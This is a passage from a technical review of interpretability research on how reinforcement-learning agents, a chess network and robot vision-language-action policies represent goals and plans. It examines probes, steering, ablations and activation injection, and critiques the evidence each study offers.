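The researcher then looked for the smallest set of channels that would do this, using backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and removes the unnecessary ones. Clamping 13 of 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a clamped region every time. Removing a single channel from the set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The other 19 channels may still play a part, because if two channels carry the same signal, the procedure can discard either one.

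The researcher describes the negative activations both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing later objectives until their turn comes. The clamping results favour the first description. If the activations suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have made that arm more attractive, but the agent avoided it.

Clamping to zero is stronger evidence than a large offset because zero is a normal activation for these regions. Later layers receive values near zero whenever the agent has collected the object there, so they probably respond to the clamp much as they do in ordinary play. Large offsets are off-distribution, like the oversized activation in channel 55, and may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The gating explanation also predicts which arms the agent will avoid, while the researcher had to search for offsets that worked.

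Even so, clamping an arm's channels to zero might have a simpler effect, because it also erases the information they carry about the object and corridor there. The agent may avoid the arm because the network no longer detects anything in it, much as subtracting the cheese vector hid the cheese. Resampling could distinguish between the two explanations. The arm's activations could be replaced first with those from a run in which the agent had already collected the object there, and then with those from a run in which a different object was still there. If the channels mark places still to visit, the agent should avoid the arm after the first replacement but not after the second.

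### What the probes and sparse autoencoders added

The researcher also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction the agent should move. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. Layers whose names begin with "fc" are fully connected.

| Predicted feature | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
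| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

According to *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, the network first identifies the target in its convolutional layers and then computes how to reach it in the fully connected ones. The figures for the target fit this account, but those for direction fit less well. For direction, conv3a already does slightly better than fc1, and fc2 improves on conv3a by less than four points.

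The probe scores at the two ends of the network may not show how much information those layers contain. In conv1a, five single channels each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five others do the same for the red key, and three for the gem. A probe on the whole layer should be able to use these detectors by giving every other channel zero weight, so its score of 20% doesn't mean that the information is missing. The researcher says that fc3 compresses the information into action probabilities and a value estimate. If so, the direction of a competent agent's next move should be easy to read from fc3, and a score near chance suggests a problem with the probe.

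Whether separate goals get separate parts depends on the layer. In conv1a, separate channels detect at least three of the four objects, and later layers combine their signals.

Channels may be the wrong units for judging whether goals share parts, because several goals could have their own directions in a layer and still overlap in every channel. To check this, the researcher trained five sparse autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many learned features as the layer had channels. When their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent's performance was 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a.

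The learned features didn't separate the objects either. The researcher clamped one feature at a time to a range of values, at a single position in a maze with an object at the end of each arm. The same feature could redirect the agent to different objects depending on the value, as single channels could. Most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so these results are weak evidence of how the agent normally chooses.

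The researcher concludes that the sharing is a property of the network, not an artefact of analysing individual channels. This is plausible, but the autoencoders' training did little to favour separating the goals. If one direction carries several goals at different strengths, a single feature can reconstruct all of them, and splitting it into four would not improve the reconstruction. The reconstructions were also almost perfect, which can happen when the penalty on active features is weak. In that case, the autoencoders may largely have copied the channels. They also processed each grid position separately, so they couldn't have found a feature defined by a pattern across several positions.

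### What one small network can show

The thesis covers one game and one reduced architecture, and most of its results come from one of the 60 checkpoints saved during training. The gating pattern appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted. One network is enough to show that an agent can pursue several objects in order without its later layers having a separate group of channels for each one, but not how common this is.

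The researcher suggests that having several goals may lead networks to share channels, whereas the single-goal maze network had dedicated cheese channels. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of goals, because the two networks also differ in depth and in how many levels they trained on. The cheese channels may not be strictly dedicated either, since cheese was the only object in those mazes and nobody could test whether the same channels would also track a key. Mini and colleagues themselves describe that network's goals as redundant and distributed. Training the 15-layer network on Heist and repeating the four identical runs would be a fairer comparison.

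### Separate goals in the weights

The results were different for an agent with many more goals. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) studies a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with about 5 million weights. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earns rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the researcher hoped the agent would keep track of its current goal internally.

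Linear probes predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next step obvious. The Heist probes have the same problem. If the blue key is still in the maze, it is the next target, so a probe can predict the target just from which keys are left.

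Steering with the Craftax probes' directions also failed to change what the agent pursued. The evidence supports the claim that these probes didn't find a direction that controls the agent's goals, but not the researcher's broader conclusion that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals. In Heist, steering with directions for particular objects also worked poorly, yet the uniform offset redirected the agent.

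The researcher had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a reward for just one activity, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. There were 12 such rewards. A penalty kept the changes to the weights small. The researcher then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent:

w′_i = w_i + m_i (w*_i − w_i)

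Here w_i is a weight in the original agent, w*_i is the same weight after the extra training, and m_i is 1 for transplanted weights and 0 for the rest. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained agent at the new activity.

The sets of weights for different activities were partly separate. Those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped heavily, which makes sense because both require exploration and combat. When the researcher transplanted two sets at once, averaging any weights they shared, the agent usually pursued both activities. Five training runs with the same reward all changed many of the same weights, whereas five random sets of that size would share almost none.

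These results show that changing a small set of weights can redirect the agent, but not that the original agent used those weights for that goal. The extra training may have created a new behavior by changing whichever weights were easiest to change, and the penalty on changes may have kept the set small. A better test would be to ablate the cow-hunting weights in the original agent and see whether it hunts fewer cows but still gathers coal as before. Sobotka's edits to DreamerV3 avoid part of this problem because they started from parameters that the trained agent's memory already seemed to depend on.

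The Craftax researcher interprets the weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, like the shards in shard theory, and found no sign of a general planner that could take any goal. On this reading, rewarding the agent for coal strengthens its existing habits for finding coal. It would be hard to use the same method to give the agent a goal unlike any it saw in training.

Shared channels in Heist and partly separate weights in Craftax are compatible. Two goals can use the same activations while different weights turn those activations into actions, as in the example where three scores all depend on m. Transplanting weights in the Heist network would directly test whether this happens there. If retraining the agent to take the red key first mainly changed the weights applied to conv4a's output and left that layer's activations almost the same, the network would have shared channels and separate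 weights for its goals.

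## Do policies act on internal representations of future moves?

Unlike the maze network, an agent with memory could store moves it will make twenty steps later. If it does, changing the stored moves should change what it does at those later steps, so researchers can test causal scope across time. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and related evidence comes from a chess network that represents later moves while choosing the next one.

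### Sokoban and its player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer's memory has 32 channels laid out like the grid, so every square has 32 activations per layer. At each time step, the network runs through all three layers three times before the agent moves, and each run is called a tick. The agent learned from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

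Agents of this design behave as though they plan. For example, they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives them extra ticks. Bush and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside the network during those ticks. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

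### Reading the routes off the memory

Bush and colleagues looked for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each feature has one of five values (up, down, left, right or never), depending on what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

They trained linear probes to predict these settings from a square's 32 activations in one layer. Each probe has only 160 weights, 32 for each setting, so it could hardly compute a route itself. Most squares have the setting "never", so the researchers used a score that gives all five settings equal weight. Unlike the probes in Craftax, these did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the Sokoban probes' input barely helped, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at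 that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Some early routes led through corridors where the agent couldn't have reached the right side of the box, but longer routes that worked replaced them in later ticks. When the agent stood still for five steps, the predictions matched its eventual moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

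The drawings are selected examples, but a behavioural test supports them. The researchers built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor and cuts the agent off from another box at the far end. If the plan grows backwards from the far end, longer corridors should need more ticks. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

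### Writing in a longer route

To find out whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that offer a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent has to walk to the part of the board where the boxes are. In the other, it has to push the last box to a target. Left alone, it takes the short route. The intervention adds a probe's direction to the activations at chosen squares:

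g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

Here g(x, y) is the list of 32 activations at a square, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for setting k. The researchers added the "never" direction to the squares on the short route at every time step. They also added the direction of travel at the start of the long route, until the agent took it. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight rotated or reflected versions of each, for 200 per type. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

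The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones, with standard deviations in brackets. The researchers scaled the random directions to a similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
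| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained probes clearly beat the random ones, but the five random probes' success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route is therefore sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Leaving out the "never" directions also lowered success much more for the agent's routes than for the box's. The success rates above 90% are probably due in good part to blocking the short route, as well as to writing in the long one.

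The lower figures for boxes don't necessarily mean the agent relies less on its box plans. Pushing a box along a longer route is harder than walking along one, because the agent must get to the correct side of the box before each turn, and a half-changed plan can leave the box stuck. The intervention's strength may also have suited one feature better than the other. All the figures in the table use the probes' directions at their original size, and Bush and colleagues found that success fell when they made the directions much larger or smaller.

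For boxes, the trained probes beat the random ones by about 76 percentage points in layer 3, but only about 25 in layer 1. Later layers may partly restore the original route after a change in layer 1.

Bush and colleagues also used the probes' directions to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding a direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the blocking box out of the way, let it solve some of them. In layer 2, the stepping direction was highly successful, while the box direction did no better than random directions. In layer 3, the box direction worked much better than the stepping direction. These results are harder to attribute to general disturbance, because success required the agent to solve a level it otherwise failed.

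The researchers repeated their changes at every step or tick until the agent made the relevant move. The results therefore show that the stored routes affect later behaviour, but not how long a single change would last in the agent's memory.

### Channels that hold planned pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another trained agent of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, activation is high at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels, with 20 holding box moves, 10 holding the agent's own moves, and 29 combining several directions. The other 37 hold the next action or the locations of objects, or show no clear pattern.

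To test whether the agent relies on what these channels store, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory of the previous step and let the network recompute their activations from the current picture. This removes only what a channel carried over from earlier steps, so it tests the channel's role across time more directly than ordinary ablation. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing the memory of random sets of 37 path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

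Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones predict moves between 10 and 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels help when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the push moves to a short-term channel.

### How the weights build a route

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could also interpret the weights that connect them. A box that the agent pushes right from column j lands in column j + 1, so the next push has to start there. One set of weights copies activation in the "box right" channel one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from the box. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from the target. In simplified form, with r(j) for the activation in column j and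 w for a positive weight:

forwards: r(j + 1) increases by w · r(j)

backwards: r(j − 1) increases by w · r(j)

Other weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the route turn. These weights are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

Walls produce negative activations, and the same weights carry these back along the route. Suppose a route covers three squares, each with an activation of 1, and ends at a wall whose activation stays at −1. At each update, every square takes the average of its own activation and that of the next square towards the wall. After three updates the squares hold 0.75, 0 and −0.75, and after six all three are negative. The blocked route has disappeared, so another can replace it. If two directions are still active at one square, the short-term channels suppress each other until only the stronger direction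 remains active.

To test whether negative activations cause the pruning, Taufeeque and colleagues made them positive. They picked moments when a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. In long-term channels, the change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases, which is strong evidence that negative activations cause the pruning there. In short-term channels, it prevented the loss in 48.9% of cases. The researchers note that negative activations in short-term channels also come from competition between directions. The test measures the plan's activations, not the agent's moves, but in one example the same change made the network plan a route through a wall.

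They also multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, to stop long routes from fading. The altered network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 for the original. The main components they identified, including the path channels and the weights that extend routes, also appeared in four other networks that they trained from different starting points.

### Do the channels control the next move?

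In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action by editing channels according to their labels. They repeated this over 10,000 steps and compared the results with those of probe-based interventions.

| What they edited | Agent took the chosen action (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
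| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7 |

The figures near 100% are weak evidence of planning because the next-action channels come just before the output. The 86.3% for box path channels is better evidence that the agent acts on its stored plan. The agent path channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included steps when it was. They may still determine the agent's moves when it isn't pushing one.

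That may also explain why the agent probe reached only 20.7% here, when similar probes succeeded in over 90% of levels for Bush and colleagues. They chose levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes first and also blocked the short route.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the agent's moves without causing them, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion fits the results for the agent's moves, but the evidence is much weaker for boxes, where the probe did almost as well as the channels.

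### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The version they studied takes only the current position as input and chooses a move in one pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

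"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. Each puzzle has only one winning first move. The paper counts each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. For each puzzle, the paper uses a slightly altered board that changes Leela's choice but has little effect on the weaker network. It then replaces Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from the altered board.

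The square where a piece lands on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

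One attention head in a late layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This was a bigger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in hard tactical positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives.

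*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move poorly, though still better than on an untrained network, so it seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The mechanism also depends on the type of position, since the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters much more when the opponent recaptures on the first move's square than in other puzzles. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line at a time.

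### When Leela finds the move and doesn't play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirmed the look-ahead but questioned how much it determines what Leela plays. They read move probabilities out of every layer and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output.

A correct move at a middle layer could be luck, since those layers play much weaker chess than the full network. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually influential, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solves. The look-ahead was present and still raised the probability of the correct move, but not by enough for Leela to play it.

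Their explanation is that the last layers favour safe moves. Most forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. When they steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This shows that a preference for safety can keep Leela from playing the winning move. It is weaker evidence that the steering uncovers a solution the network has already found, because on a general set of puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Giving less weight to threats helps in puzzles built around sacrifices, whatever caused the original mistake.

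Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced the network's layers with sparse approximations, whose learned features are easier to interpret, and traced which features contributed to each candidate move. In one position, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. They traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence, though one position can't show how common the problem is. They also found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This fits Cruz's evidence for several lines of play but doesn't show that the network weighs them against each other.

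### Is acting on a stored plan the same as planning?

A network could store a route and follow it without having planned it. It might have learned to recognise thousands of board patterns and recall a suitable route for each, and editing the route would still change the agent's behaviour. The interventions show that the route affects what the agent does, so the disagreement is about how the network arrives at it.

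The evidence favours planning in the Sokoban agent. The agent builds its route step by step, needs more time for longer corridors, and replaces blocked routes through a mechanism that researchers can see in the weights and interrupt. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its checklist for this kind of agent, which lists probing results separately from features of planning such as revising an infeasible route.

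The case for planning is weakest on evaluation. The agent rejects routes that hit walls, but it doesn't seem to compare the lengths of those that work. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually prefers short routes because they reach the target first, not because the plan records their length. This doesn't rule out planning, since breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, also finds the shortest path by reaching it first.

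Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The label fits only if connecting boxes to targets counts as the agent's own goal rather than just the task it learned. Their account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan.

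The evidence for planning is weaker in Leela than in the Sokoban agent. Leela's network represents later moves and uses them, but these studies don't show it rejecting a bad line and building a better one, as the Sokoban agent does. Most interventions on Leela's look-ahead also remove or corrupt information about a later move. An experiment closer to those on the Sokoban agent would write a different third move into the network's activations and check whether Leela switches to a first move that prepares for it.

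## Do robot policies respond to the object or to the place where it used to be?

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot policy that puts the alphabet soup in a basket when told to. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. This mistake is similar to that of the mouse that ran to an empty corner, and it could have the same cause if the basket always stood in nearly the same place during training.

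### From picture and instruction to motor command

A vision-language-action model is a policy network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to relate pictures to text, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of skilled robot operation. The maze, Heist and Sokoban agents learned from reward instead.

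One widely studied example is pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language part processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses that part's activations at every layer to produce the movement. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing it. The expert produces up to 50 actions at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps.

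SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 also have separate action parts but connect them differently. OpenVLA uses a single network that picks each of the seven numbers in turn from 256 possible values, and its variant OpenVLA-OFT outputs the numbers directly.

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten. When the objects start in unfamiliar positions, pi-0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the suite. The policy might be sending the robot to the object's usual position, or it might detect the new position but fail to grasp the object there. Editing one learned feature can't distinguish these explanations, because any feature that responds to the object in training also responds to its usual position.

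### Playing one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tried to separate them with a larger intervention, which they call activation injection. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A. Then they ran task B and, at every time step t, overwrote the activations at the chosen layers with those from the same step of the recording:

h_t(B) ← h_t(A)

The main experiment on pi-0.5 overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The researchers reasoned that if these activations stood for a task, such as picking up the cup, the policy would use the current scene to find the cup. If they stood for a movement to a fixed place, the arm would repeat its path from task A.

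To measure which task the arm followed, they compared the direction of each action under injection, a_t, with the corresponding actions in ordinary runs of the two tasks:

Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t(A)) − cos(a_t, a_t(B))

override rate = P( Δ_t > 0.05, given that |Δ_t| > 0.05 )

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a positive Δ_t means the action is more like task A's. The condition leaves out near-ties, where the action resembles both tasks' actions about equally. A second version of the rate includes near-ties and counts how often Δ_t is above zero.

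| Model | Episodes | Override, near-ties left out (%) | Override, near-ties included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 |

For X-VLA, 60% of comparisons were near-ties, so the 99.8% describes less than half of the data. The 6.7% for GR00T N1.5 comes from 180 episodes and a different measure, which compares gripper velocity instead of the whole action. Only 5.6% of those comparisons were near-ties, so most of the drop from 57.0% must come from the change of measure.

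SmolVLA's 52.1% isn't directly comparable with the figure for pi-0.5 either. It is the average of 78.6% from injecting the action part and 25.6% from injecting the vision-language part. The researchers also replaced only what each layer added to the running total of activations in SmolVLA, but replaced the total itself in pi-0.5. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate, but the weaker intervention could also explain it.

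As a control, the researchers injected random vectors of the same size as the recorded activations into pi-0.5. The resulting actions were closer to task A's than to task B's half the time in a first test of 50 episodes, as expected by chance, and 45.5% of the time in a second test of 200. The random injections often made the policy fail at task B, but they didn't make it perform task A, so the content of the recorded activations matters.

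### Does an override show that the policy ignores the object?

The control leaves the main question open, because the recorded activations depend on both the object and its position. For pi-0.5, the procedure also nearly guarantees a high override rate. After the expert's last layer, the network only converts activations into actions, so overwriting that layer gives the arm the recorded movements. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from which the recorded actions had started, the injected policy reproduced those actions exactly. Copying the last layer would replay the recorded movement even in a policy that located every object perfectly, because that layer would still have to hold a specific movement.

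This would also explain why the amount of training data made no difference. The researchers fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the demonstrations for one suite, and injection overrode the task in all 54 episodes each time.

The choice of tasks is another difficulty. Of the 1,968 episodes with pi-0.5, 1,614 came from the goal suite, in which all ten tasks take place in the same scene. Task A's objects were therefore in their usual places during task B, and a policy that looked for them would have gone to the same places as one that repeated its old path.

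The override rate is also a loose measure of path-following. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps, pi-0.5's actions still counted as task A's in 70% to 87% of episodes, depending on the model version. Their stricter test compared the shapes of whole paths. The arm's path was closer to task A's in 91% of 270 goal-suite episodes and 86% of 44 spatial-suite episodes, but in only 46% of 24 longer tasks. They attribute the 46% to injected runs often ending early.

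### Moving the object on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after fine-tuning pi-0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then swapped activations between the task of putting a plush toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one.

With the block-stacking activations injected, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, even though the instruction was about the toy. With the toy-task activations injected and an instruction to stack blocks, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. The arm never performed the wrong task without injection, and did so in one of 48 trials with random directions injected.

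The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the injected policy went to the recorded position. It closed its gripper on empty air or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

They interpret this as evidence that the movement is tied to coordinates. But here they did reuse the recorded random numbers, so the injected policy was replaying movements it had made when the object was still in its old place. Without injection, the policy given the instruction for the same task reached for the object in its new position. This comparison is more direct evidence, and suggests that this policy responds to the object, at least over short distances.

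Researchers could learn more from the resampling test by recording one task with the object in several places and swapping one component's activations at a time between runs, starting in the earlier layers. If a component carries the object's position, activations from a run with the object further left should move the arm's target left. If no component had this effect, a memorised route would be more plausible. Grant and colleagues suggest shifting the whole simulated scene to test whether the movement depends on absolute coordinates or on positions relative to other objects.

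### Choosing the goal and producing the movement

Grant and colleagues argue that, in models with separate parts, the vision-language part selects the goal and the action part produces the movement. Injecting SmolVLA's action part sent the arm to the wrong places, while injecting its vision-language part mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. Stalling is weak evidence about goals, since many kinds of damage could cause it.

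The probe results support this, though some of the differences are small. In SmolVLA, probes recovered much more of the robot's physical state from the action part than from the vision-language part. In pi-0.5, probes identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy at the vision-language part's best layer. In the action part, accuracy was 66.4% at the best layer and 62.6% at the last.

Grant and colleagues also tried to supply a goal directly. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added the difference between the activations for the real instruction and the activations for the filler. The table shows how often each policy completed the chosen task, in per cent.

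| Condition | pi-0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler plus the difference | 75 | 52 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler plus another task's difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the five models, the edit restored much of the lost success, and the controls didn't. This is better evidence than the injections gave, because the rest of the network still had to locate the objects and produce a suitable movement. Some of the effect is unsurprising, since adding the difference at an early layer comes close to putting the instruction back, much as subtracting the cheese vector hid the cheese. The pi-0.5 result is more informative, because a single direction added at every position of the instruction was enough. The experiment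 doesn't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

### Instructions that reach the network but don't change the action

OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5 rely on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't make the task clear. The scene provides much more information about the task in the object suite than in the goal suite, where only the instruction specifies which of the ten tasks to do. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of object-suite trials but only 12% of goal-suite trials, compared with 100% and 98% when the instruction was correct. GR00T N1.5's success rates fell to 70% and 0% with an empty instruction.

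An empty instruction is also outside the training distribution, so it may disrupt a policy that doesn't need the missing information. This might be why SmolVLA failed all 500 object-suite trials without an instruction. Misleading instructions partly avoid this problem. When the instruction named the wrong object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of object-suite trials, but in only 4% to 10% of goal-suite trials. Pi-0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 trials in which it was told not to. Jiang and colleagues' robots also tended to go for the originally named object after the instruction changed.

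Probes on the late layers nevertheless classified the type of instruction the policy had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Information about the instruction therefore reaches these layers even when it doesn't change the behaviour. But the types of instruction also differ in length and wording, so a probe could classify them without any information about which object the instruction names.

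Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name but not the scene, and found no significant change in where pi-0.5's gripper ended up. They conclude that pi-0.5 needs an object name to start a task, but that the name doesn't determine where the gripper goes. Something in the instruction must affect where it goes, though, because pi-0.5 succeeds in 93% of goal-suite trials, where ten tasks share one scene. The policy may rely on the verb or the destination.

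### Switching off learned features

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five models and matched the learned features to 79 concepts, such as "open" and "bowl". They then removed one learned feature at a time. This had no effect on success in 28% of the concept and task pairs for SmolVLA, 54% for pi-0.5, 59% for GR00T N1.5, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They think several learned features carry the same concept, though some may play no part in the task.

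In most layers of the action parts of pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose learned features by what the robot was doing when the features changed. They reduced each gripper path to a few key moments, such as a grasp or a release, and grouped similar moments from different rollouts of the same task. They scored each feature by how sharply its activation changed within five time steps of those moments. They then set the top-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and ran every LIBERO task five times per feature.

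In OpenVLA, this lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Doing the same to features chosen for their high activation lowered it only to about 64%, and doing it to random features had no noticeable effect. Each average covers 1,000 rollouts, so this is good evidence that timing helps to find influential features in OpenVLA.

Choosing features for timing rather than for high activation made little difference in pi-0.5. Removing any one of the tested features from its vision-language part lowered average success by less than five percentage points, from about 97%. Removing a top feature by either measure from its action expert reduced average success to below 25%, and usually to almost zero, while removing a random feature from the expert left it above 70%.

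If a feature represented something specific to one task, such as its object, removing it should harm that task more than others. Jin and colleagues tested this with features selected from particular tasks. Removing a feature from OpenVLA lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the task it was selected from and by 17.3 on a different task. In pi-0.5, where they weakened each feature by 30% instead of removing it, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. These features probably serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping, so the results provide little evidence about whether the policy follows objects or places.

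The autoencoders may also matter less than the size of the change. In the last layer of pi-0.5's expert, weakening the selected feature by 40% lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%. Changes of the same size lowered it to 79.5% along a principal component and to 89.0% along a random direction.

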